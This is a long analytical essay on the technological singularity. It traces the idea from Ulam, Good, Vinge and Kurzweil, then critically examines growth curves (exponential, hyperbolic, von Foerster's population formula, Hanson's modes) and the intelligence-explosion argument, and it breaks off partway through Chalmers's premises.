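# The technological singularity as the end of human existence as we know it

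## What does the singularity claim say?

The technological singularity is a predicted transition after which human affairs can no longer continue as we know them, or after which nobody living now can foresee them. Most versions tie the transition to the arrival of minds more capable than human ones, whether machines, enhanced people or a combination of the two. This use of the word dates to a conversation in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its present meaning in 1983 and 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a much wider readership in 2005. In July 2026 Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and SpaceXAI, claimed that the singularity had already arrived.

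In its common form, the claim is that technological change will speed up until it reaches a breaking point, biological brains will merge with computers, and the resulting minds will be beyond the understanding of anyone alive today. People often add that the process is irreversible, so human existence as we know it will end for good. None of the writers discussed below made quite this claim. It combines ideas that several people wrote about over about fifty years, for different purposes, and some of their original claims were more modest than the later retellings.

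### Where the pieces come from

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". He recorded only that one sentence about the conversation, in his own words rather than von Neumann's. It doesn't give a mechanism or a date, or mention thinking machines.

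Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, gives some idea of what he may have had in mind. He described a crisis caused by technology outgrowing a world that had become "both undersized and underorganized". Since the eighteenth century, industry had always had more territory and more political room to expand into, and both were running out. This is a worry about safety and government, and it doesn't depend on anything ever being smarter than a person.

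The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, observed that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. If machine intelligence reached a ceiling, Good thought specially bred human geniuses might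 bring about the explosion in science instead, though he bet that there was no such ceiling.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the short version of this argument that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are and could produce machines better than itself. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. An intelligence explosion is a loop in which machines design better machines, with each generation arriving sooner or improving more than the last.

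Given the definition, the first part of this inference is hard to fault, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at machine design. But the explosion requires each improvement to make the next one large enough, or quick enough, to keep the process going, and Good wrote "unquestionably" here instead of giving an argument. His mood was also far from that of the later literature, as his paper opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

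Vinge used the word "singularity" for the change that would follow the creation of intelligences greater than our own. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists his opinion piece in the January 1983 *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He argued there that once people create such intelligences, history reaches a transition as opaque to us as the centre of a black hole. He gave the full statement ten years later in *What is the Singularity?* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and used an analogy to explain why everything after the transition should go so fast. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, in which every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run the trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. If machines ran them much faster still, the gap between them and us would be like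 the one between us and other animals.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence and thought that von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress. For his own part he wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would ever properly absorb. He then gave four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
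2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes, and if one failed, the others would remain open. But the four routes are not fully independent, since by his own account the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. He also based his forecast that the event would occur between 2005 and 2030 largely on the hardware trend.

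The routes also give people different roles. The first involves no people once the machine is running. In the second and third, which Vinge called "intelligence amplification", people are components or users. He thought amplification was probably easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in us, and building on a working mind should be simpler than working out what a mind is and then making one. He remarked that a PhD holder with a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly altered version of the paper published in *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge (1993) admitted that he had hoped amplification would also prove safer, but could not show that it would. Amplified individuals would form "a rather sinister elite" with a competitive streak that millions of years of evolution had made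 deadly, while a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

He did not regard the event as certain either. If the philosophers who deny that machines can think are right, or if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe, then hardware progress would level off for want of machines able to do the design work, and the result would be a golden age and also an end of progress. In 2007 he gave a whole talk under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

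*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) added a theory of history and made the merger of people and machines central. Merger here means joining a biological brain and computational processes into one thinking system. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each using the information-processing methods of the one before to build the next. The epochs are physics and chemistry, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the matter of the universe. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. Kurzweil explains the sequence of epochs by the "law of accelerating returns", his thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, progress exponentially.

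Kurzweil argues for merging with machines, rather than only building better ones, because brains and machines have different strengths. The brain has about a hundred trillion connections working at once and is superb at recognising patterns, but its basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Machines are fast, have far greater capacity and can share knowledge. Kurzweil argues that combining the two would overcome the brain's limits. His 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*, kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

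Kurzweil's quotations from his predecessors show how the claim has changed as writers repeated it. He presents Ulam's sentence as a quotation from von Neumann, omits the words about changes in how people live, and interprets it as describing exponential growth, which Ulam did not mention. He also quotes Good's famous passage but stops just before its last condition. In the fuller text, which Vinge reproduces, the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

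### The argument in steps

Together, the pieces form a five-step argument. At each step, a person could accept everything before it and still disagree on at least one point.

1. Technological change accelerates towards a breaking point. Is it really accelerating towards a single point, or only growing, or growing in some fields and stalling in others?
2. The acceleration yields minds beyond the human level, which then improve on themselves. Would AI that improves AI produce a sudden jump?
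3. People merge with these minds, or the minds displace them. How far can a living brain be joined to a computer? Could a brain be copied or replaced, and would the person survive?
4. The resulting beings are no longer human, and we cannot comprehend them. Would the result still be human, and would it be a loss if it were not? Why would later minds be beyond our understanding, and can people understand what AI systems produce even now?
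5. There is no way back. Could anyone stop the change, or undo it?

A chain like this is weaker than it seems. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold should give the whole chain about 33 per cent. The steps also depend on one another less than their order implies. On Vinge's reading, von Neumann described the first step without the second. The second could also happen without the first, since a single unexpected discovery in a decade of slow progress would be enough for Vinge's argument. He thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

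The third step covers two different outcomes. People might merge with the new minds, in which case something continuous with us would go on, however changed. Or the new minds might displace people, which would not require any change in human nature. Ordinary humans might then live on, unaltered but unimportant, or die out. Either outcome could count as the end of human existence as we know it, but each needs its own evidence, and an argument that brains can join with computers does not show that machines will displace people.

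The fourth step also conflates being non-human with being incomprehensible. A lizard is non-human but fairly easy to understand. A being could also be human by descent, memory and self-description and still think thoughts that no present-day person could follow.

As for the fifth, Vinge and Kurzweil mean different things by inevitability. Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only let someone else gain it. Kurzweil's word "irreversibly" means that the change can't be undone once it has happened. This doesn't follow from Vinge's argument, because people may later be able to reverse a change that nobody could have prevented.

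### Where Vinge and Kurzweil part

Vinge and Kurzweil disagree about what the singularity is, though readers tend to assume they share one theory because they use the same word and Kurzweil quotes Vinge with approval. Vinge means the appearance of superhuman intelligence by any of four routes, one of which is a close link between people and computers. Kurzweil means the "culmination of the merger" of biological thinking with technology, after which he expects no distinction between human and machine to remain. If machines surpassed humans without merging with them, Vinge's prediction would come true, but the central part of Kurzweil's would be false.

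They also differ over the timing. Vinge pictures a distinct event and asks what the world will look like a month or two later, or a day or two. Kurzweil describes a "future period" of very rapid change. He concedes that growth rates will stay finite, and says the changes will only *appear* to be a break with history, and only to people who have not enhanced themselves.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity has no finite value. Kurzweil's example is the function *y* = 1/*x*. As *x* shrinks towards zero, *y* grows past every limit, and at zero it is undefined. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, which is surrounded by an event horizon, the boundary from beyond which no light reaches an outside observer. Kurzweil, in an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, explained the singularity as "an event horizon that's hard to see beyond".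 But a quantity can grow without limit and still be predictable, as 1/*x* is for every value of *x* above zero. The future could also be unpredictable even if every measured quantity stayed modest. Anyone who argues from a steep curve to an unknowable future therefore needs a further reason to connect the two.

Vinge is stricter than Kurzweil about what we can know of life after the singularity, at least in conversation. In a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly, which Elon University reproduces, he called his own view "very narrow". He said that if people make machines as smart as themselves, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, "the end of the human era" will come with them, and things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Kurzweil grants that the capabilities of a far more intelligent civilisation are difficult to envision, but holds that the human ability to model reality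 lets us say meaningful things about it, and he devotes much of a very long book to doing so. Yet Vinge's own 1993 essay also speculates about the societies of posthumans, descendants or creations of ours whose capacities lie far outside the human range. It discusses human extinction, human-like minds kept as components of larger ones, and immortality, all reasoned from his notion of "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind and not merely faster.

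The sharpest difference, for the claim that human existence ends, concerns the word "human". Kurzweil's definition is that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The magazine article *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) changes this to "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered". Kurzweil does not say in either sentence that life will stop being human, and his 2005 book describes the world after the singularity as one that is "still human but that transcends our biological roots". Irreversible transformation is a much weaker claim than the end of humanity. Farming irreversibly transformed human life, since a planet of eight billion people cannot go back to foraging, but it did not end humanity. Even Ulam's sentence includes the qualifier "as we know them".

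Vinge uses stronger language. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes the best-known line of his essay, that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended". That line predicts the end of an era, though Vinge allowed that the physical extinction of the human race was also possible. Given the choice, he would ask for an outcome in which "humans themselves would become their own successors" and those who stayed unaltered were treated benignly. This is the best of the several cases he considered, and the one most like Kurzweil's picture.

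Kurzweil's gentler word, "merger", may not fit his own prediction. He expects that by 2100 the machine part of our minds will outdo the unaided brain by a factor of trillions of trillions, which would leave the biological part contributing next to nothing. Kurzweil says that what makes us human is the urge to reach past our limits, not our tissue. His answer depends on that definition, and a reader who defines "human" by the body, or by an ordinary human life and death, will see in the same prediction something close to Vinge's end of the human era.

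### Three schools and their quarrels

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools of thought. He disliked seeing them blended into what he called "Singularity paste". He attributed to each school a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
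|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can date new technologies with fair precision | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Only a mind at least as smart can tell what a superhuman mind would do, so the future is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
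| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process surges to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

Superintelligence here means a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. The third school bases its strong claim on an analogy with nuclear fission. A chain reaction grows on its own if each split atom causes, on average, slightly more than one other to split, and dies out if the average is slightly less than one. The second school uses the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

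Yudkowsky says the three core claims support one another. That seems right, since better minds are likely to arrive sooner if change feeds on itself, and the future is likely to be stranger if better minds can improve themselves. But the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who predicts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecaster contradicts the event-horizon school by claiming to foresee what superhuman minds will do. He also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, because progress should leave the old curve and run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons once such minds do the research.

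The popular argument usually combines the strong versions of all three. It relies on smooth curves to predict a date, a runaway loop to make the transition sudden, and an absolute horizon to justify calling the result incomprehensible. Evidence for one of these can therefore count against another. Another decade of computing progress along the predicted curve would support accelerating change, but it would also mean that no explosion had bent the curve upwards in that time. The three core claims are compatible, but they support a milder forecast: change will probably keep getting faster, minds better than ours may come of it and help to make better ones still, and the world they make will be strange to us. The conclusion that existence will no longer be human, and can never be human again, needs further argument at nearly every step.

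## Is technological change accelerating towards a single point?

The argument starts from the claim that technological change is speeding up towards a breaking point. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known case for this, but others had drawn such curves before him. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), he later extended the law to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen. Whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its mathematical form, and writers on the singularity often conflate different forms.

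### What Kurzweil plots

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolutionary processes speed up through feedback, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more money and effort into it, which increases the growth rate. He treats biology and technology as one such process. Its early steps took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and by 2001 a fundamental change of method took only a few years.

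His strongest evidence comes from computing. He plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady percentage growth would make a straight line on his graph, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

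Five technologies produced this curve in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and then flattening as the method reaches its limits. Growth continues because another method takes over as the old one flattens. He expected the shrinking of transistors on flat chips to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next. He thinks innovation faces no shortage comparable to the lack of food that stops a rabbit population from growing, because better tools make further tools easier to design, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new options.

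From this he infers that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years gives almost 15,000 such years in a century. But his claim about the doubling rate is hard to check, because nobody has defined a year of "progress" in general the way people can measure computing power per dollar.

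Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. So *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. To match the upward bend in his data he adds spending on computers, which grows exponentially on a schedule of its own. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate also grows exponentially. (The simplified formula in his essay works out as something slower, with time squared in the exponent, but the curve he fits to his data is a true double exponential.)

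### Which curves reach infinity

In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its size:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*

The solution is *x* = *x*₀ · e^(*at*), where *x*₀ is the starting value and *a* is the growth rate. The doubling time is constant at ln 2/*a*, or about 0.69/*a*. However large *x* becomes, it is finite on every date, so an exponential curve has no singular point.

An exponential curve has no "knee" either, the point beyond which Kurzweil writes that growth turns explosive. The bend in the graph comes from the choice of axes. Moving along the curve by one doubling time has the same effect as halving the vertical scale. Someone who drew the curve a century earlier, on suitably scaled axes, would have seen the same bend just before their own time.

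Hyperbolic growth needs stronger feedback, so that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets bigger:

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^(1+*b*), with *b* above zero

When *b* = 1, the solution is *x* = *x*₀/(1 − *a* · *x*₀ · *t*). Each time *x* doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and the total never exceeds 40 years, however many doublings there are. At 40 years the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity. Smaller positive values of *b* delay this but don't prevent it, because each doubling still takes only 1/2^*b* times as long as the one before, which keeps the total time finite.

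A shrinking doubling time does not by itself show that growth is accelerating towards a single point. The table compares four kinds of growth that all start with a doubling time of 20 years. In the double-exponential row, the growth rate itself doubles every 20 years.

| Growth | Successive doubling times in years | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: the same amount every year | 20, 40, 80, 160 | Never |
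| Exponential | 20, 20, 20, 20 | Never |
| Double exponential | 20, 11.7, 8.3, 6.4 | Never |
| Hyperbolic, *b* = 1 | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | After 40 years |

Kurzweil's law therefore contains no mathematical singularity, even in its double-exponential form, and he agrees that growth rates stay finite. Some of his critics miss this. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes Kurzweil's claim that one large advance will take 14 years and the next only seven, keeps halving the interval, and soon reaches an absurd result. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, as Kurzweil says, successive twenty-year portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but their sum grows without limit, so they never converge on a final date.

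Kurzweil's model would give such a date if spending on computers rose in proportion to computing power, instead of independently of it as in his equations. Knowledge would then grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the hyperbolic case with *b* = 1. Whether there is a singular point therefore depends on how strongly the output of a process feeds back into its inputs.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

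World population is the most famous test of a hyperbolic formula. In November 1960 *Science* published a paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They reasoned that crowding harms most species, but that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its difficulties and might grow faster. They fitted a formula on this pattern to 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years. With the constants that *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) lists, it reads:

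population in billions = 179/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the worked case above. Population becomes infinite late in 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) explains that the choice of Friday 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years.

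| Middle of | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.1 |

For a generation, the formula's predictions looked too low. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. Because the formula assumes a rate that keeps rising, the population had to fall behind its predictions eventually, and it did in the mid-1990s. In October 2026, a few weeks before the formula's doomsday date, world population is a little over eight billion.

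The fit failed partly because humans cannot reproduce as fast as the formula eventually requires. With an exponent near 1, the doubling time is always about half the time left before the singular date. In 1960 the formula required a doubling in 33 years, which was possible, and the real one took about 39. In 2020 it required a doubling in three and a half years, which no human population could manage whatever its technology. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth law. The approximation holds only while population is small compared with a fixed scale. That condition fails near the singular date, so the formula is least reliable where it predicts the most extreme growth.

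The more important reason is social. For most of history, extra output led to population growth, and more people produced more inventions. In the twentieth century, extra output stopped having this effect because richer and better-educated families had fewer children. The model could not account for this change because population size was the only factor it included.

Yakovenko's refit tests whether one divided by the population falls in a straight line, as it does when population grows hyperbolically with an exponent of 1. The line reaches zero at the singular date. The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and it points to 2030. Before 1700 growth was much slower, and after 2000 the points bend away from zero. Von Foerster applied his curve to two thousand years, but it describes only these three centuries well. Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion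 in 2030. This is a much bolder claim than his finding that the hyperbola has ended, because it assumes that the fall in population will mirror its rise. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak in the 2080s, at more than ten billion.

### Does the economy follow the same curve?

Economic output is a better guide to technology than population, because people can spend wealth on things other than children. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the history of output, the world economy's successive doublings since the year 0 took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last ending in 1975. Output accelerated enormously over that period, roughly following a hyperbola, but the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that took longer.

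Economists have a good explanation for the acceleration. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. Doubling an economy's workers and machines roughly doubles its output, and if its stock of ideas grows as well, output more than doubles. When some of the extra output is reinvested in workers, machines and ideas, growth accelerates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to fit a hyperbolic law to this history, using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks to the equation to account for events such as plagues and lucky inventions. He found *b* = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the fitted model, the median year for output to become infinite was 2047, and the probability that it never would was about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

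That tiny probability holds only if the equation is right, and Roodman does not take its result literally, since it would break the laws of physics. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise greatly, with AI as the likeliest cause, or it might collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

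Recent growth is evidence against the hyperbola. With Roodman's exponent, each doubling should take about 68 per cent as long as the one before, so the fifteen-year doubling that ended in 1975 should have been followed by doublings of about ten and seven years. But the next took 20 years, and by Roodman's figures the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, which is close to a plain exponential.

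Roodman replies that the steady growth is the real puzzle. Standard models produce it only when economists assume it from the start, and its most natural source, population growth, has fallen fourfold in the United States since the 1820s. He therefore thinks the last two centuries could be a temporary departure from the longer trend. That is possible, but those two centuries also have by far the best data.

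The older figures are very weak. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* remarks that any curve will fit them unless the modeller specifies what errors to expect. The economist Brad De Long produced the standard series of ancient output from population estimates by assuming that people lived near subsistence, so for most of history a hyperbola in output largely repeats the one in population and is not independent evidence.

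The fits also disagree on the date. Von Foerster's formula gives 2026 and Yakovenko's gives 2030. Roodman's median is 2047, and Johansen and Sornette found 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. The economist Robin Hanson's best hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004. If the process were heading for a single point, fits to different series, made at different times, should give much the same date.

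### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson himself preferred a different description. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) he treats history as a few long periods of ordinary exponential growth, each much faster than the last. Small sectors often grow faster than the economy around them, but they usually slow down when they run up against its size. Very occasionally one of them transforms the whole economy, which then grows at the new sector's pace. His preferred model also lets the changeovers be sudden or gradual, and it gives these modes:

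| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size (for comparison) | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

In each growth mode, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If another mode follows with a jump of the same size, Hanson calculates that the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Such a mode could start within the next century, and within six years of anyone noticing it, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he later named human-level machine intelligence as the kind of tool that could set it off.

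The precision is misleading, since it comes from three ratios, one of which concerns the brains of animals. A second model of Hanson's fits the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time anywhere between two and a half weeks and four years. His estimates of when the next mode will begin vary even more, and two of them, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published. His own language softened during the year. In the May 2000 version the conclusion "seems hard to escape", while by December Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" it. Econlib (2008) quotes a later form of the estimate, in which growth speeds up between 60-fold and 250-fold and the economy doubles in a week to a month. (Dividing his fifteen-year doubling time by those factors gives three weeks to three months.)

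Hanson tested his method on old data. Using only figures up to 1900, the second model predicted that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred model did worse, forecasting 22-fold growth. It also implied that growth would keep accelerating towards a doubling time of about six years, but there was no sign of that in the two decades after he wrote.

Hanson's model doesn't require a curve that rises to infinity at a single point, because each growth mode has a constant doubling time. It allows for one more large jump in the growth rate, after which he expects physical limits to stop the acceleration within a few decades.

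### Objections, and Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil's broader charts plot milestones such as the first cells, the first humans and the invention of the computer, and show the gaps between them shrinking. In reply to the complaint that he chose the milestones himself, he drew another chart using fifteen lists from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and again got a straight line. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but all fifteen lists may share a bias. People know far more about the recent past and divide it more finely, so a modern compiler may count the telephone and the computer separately while giving a hundred thousand years of stone tools a single entry.

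Kevin Kelly made a sharper objection in The Technium, his online book. Both axes of the charts are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures time before the present. The period from ten years ago to one year ago therefore takes up as much room as the period from ten million years ago to one million, and the line can only run towards the present. Kelly concluded that the singularity will always seem to be "just about now". A similar list of milestones drawn up in 1900 would probably have produced a line heading for 1900. Kelly also noticed that Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years short of the present, and that continuing it gives strange results.

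A reply in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) defends the charts as meant only to show that change has accelerated in the past, and says that extending the line is not valid. For looking ahead, it recommends an ordinary time axis, for example to plot how quickly people took up the telephone, television and mobile phones. The reply is fair, but it means the charts can't be used as evidence for a date. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) added that his metaphor had always been an event horizon, not a point of infinity. This changes the claim from how fast things change to how much people can foresee, which no growth curve can settle.

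The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, argued that Kurzweil mistook S-curves for exponentials. The usual formula for an S-curve is d*x*/d*t* = *r* · *x* · (1 − *x*/*K*), where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. When *x* has reached 1 per cent of the ceiling, its growth rate is only 1 per cent below that of a pure exponential, a difference that ordinary noise in the data would hide. A long record of seemingly exponential growth therefore cannot rule out a ceiling. Modis fitted an S-curve to the milestones and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around the end of the twentieth century.

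Kurzweil replies that single technologies level off but the series of technologies does not. Computing had already moved to a new technology four times when he wrote, which is respectable evidence that it could do so again. But nothing in his account guarantees that the next technology will be ready in time, or that it will improve faster than the last. He also accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, and expects these limits to matter within a couple of centuries. His own account therefore implies that the whole series is an S-curve too, with a very high ceiling. He and Modis disagree about where that ceiling is, and we can't settle this from the shape of the curve so far.

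In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, tried to estimate the rate of innovation. He counted the important innovations in a published history of science and technology by date and divided the counts by world population. The rate peaked in 1873 and had been falling since. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary, which is a reasonable complaint, but it applies to his own milestone charts and to such charts in general.

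A better reply to Huebner is that he counted innovations per person. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate per person could fall by three-quarters without reducing the total, and the total is what changes the world. Still, if each person contributes less, growth comes to depend on adding more people. Roodman discusses related evidence that research is yielding fewer ideas for the same effort. He shows that growth can still accelerate if the economy keeps turning its larger output into more workers, machines and research.

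Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in his 2016 history of American growth that the inventions that spread between 1870 and 1970, such as electricity, the car, running water and antibiotics, changed daily life in ways that could happen only once. His main measure of innovation's effect on the economy is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Since 1970 it has grown at only about a third of its rate between 1920 and 1970. Kurzweil responds to such arguments by saying that economic statistics miss much of what technology gives people, since a dollar now buys far more computing than it once did.

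Output statistics do miss a great deal of progress, but they also did so in the past. Between the 1880s and the 1960s child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent, and output figures capture very little of what that meant to parents. To defend the claim of steady acceleration, Kurzweil would need to show that the statistics understate progress by more now than they did then, and by enough to turn the measured slowdown into a speed-up.

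Recent work on productivity goes further than Gordon. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that total factor productivity grows in a straight line, by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this against the usual exponential assumption and found strong evidence for the straight line across countries and periods, even when the statistical method started out biased against that result. Professional forecasters' predictions also fit the straight line better. Under additive growth, every doubling takes twice as long as the last, whereas a singularity would need doublings to take less and less time. *Additive Growth* does allow the yearly amount to change from one historical period to another, which leaves room for rare jumps like the ones Hanson describes.

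### What acceleration can establish

The human economy has sped up enormously over thousands of years, and by Kurzweil's measure computing also sped up for most of the twentieth century. It is therefore risky to assume that the next century will change no faster than the last, because people in 1700 could have made the same assumption and would have been badly wrong.

The evidence for a single point is much weaker. Exponential and double-exponential curves have no such point. A hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at a particular date, but no real quantity does, so the date is only a limit on how long the formula can hold. Johansen and Sornette read it that way and expect an abrupt change to a new regime. The curve doesn't show what the new regime will be like. Population is the one case where the date has nearly arrived, and there the new regime turned out to be a slowdown that began decades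 earlier.

We also can't infer much about human life as a whole from a steep curve in one technology. Kurzweil's formula, fitted to his data, implies that the computing power $1,000 could buy rose about 250 trillion-fold between 1900 and 2000. Yet American output per person kept growing at its usual rate, and people were still born, worked and died in recognisably human ways. Computing had become vastly cheaper, but the economy still depended on things that had not, including researchers' time.

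Historically, more output led to more people and so more inventors, but this feedback ended when richer families chose to have fewer children. Machines that could do research would restore it, because an economy can use its extra output to build more of them. Whether growth would then become hyperbolic depends on how much further progress each round of machine research makes possible. Past curves can't be used to estimate this because they reflect the work of human researchers.

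## Would AI that improves AI produce a sudden jump?

The number of human researchers grows slowly, and their abilities hardly change from one generation to the next. But a company could run as many copies of a machine researcher as its computers can handle, and each new version could be better at the work than the last. This is the loop that Good thought was bound to end in an intelligence explosion. It can also slow down, if the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them.

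### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument. By AI he means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
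2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine we could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, for instance with faster hardware or better learning procedures.

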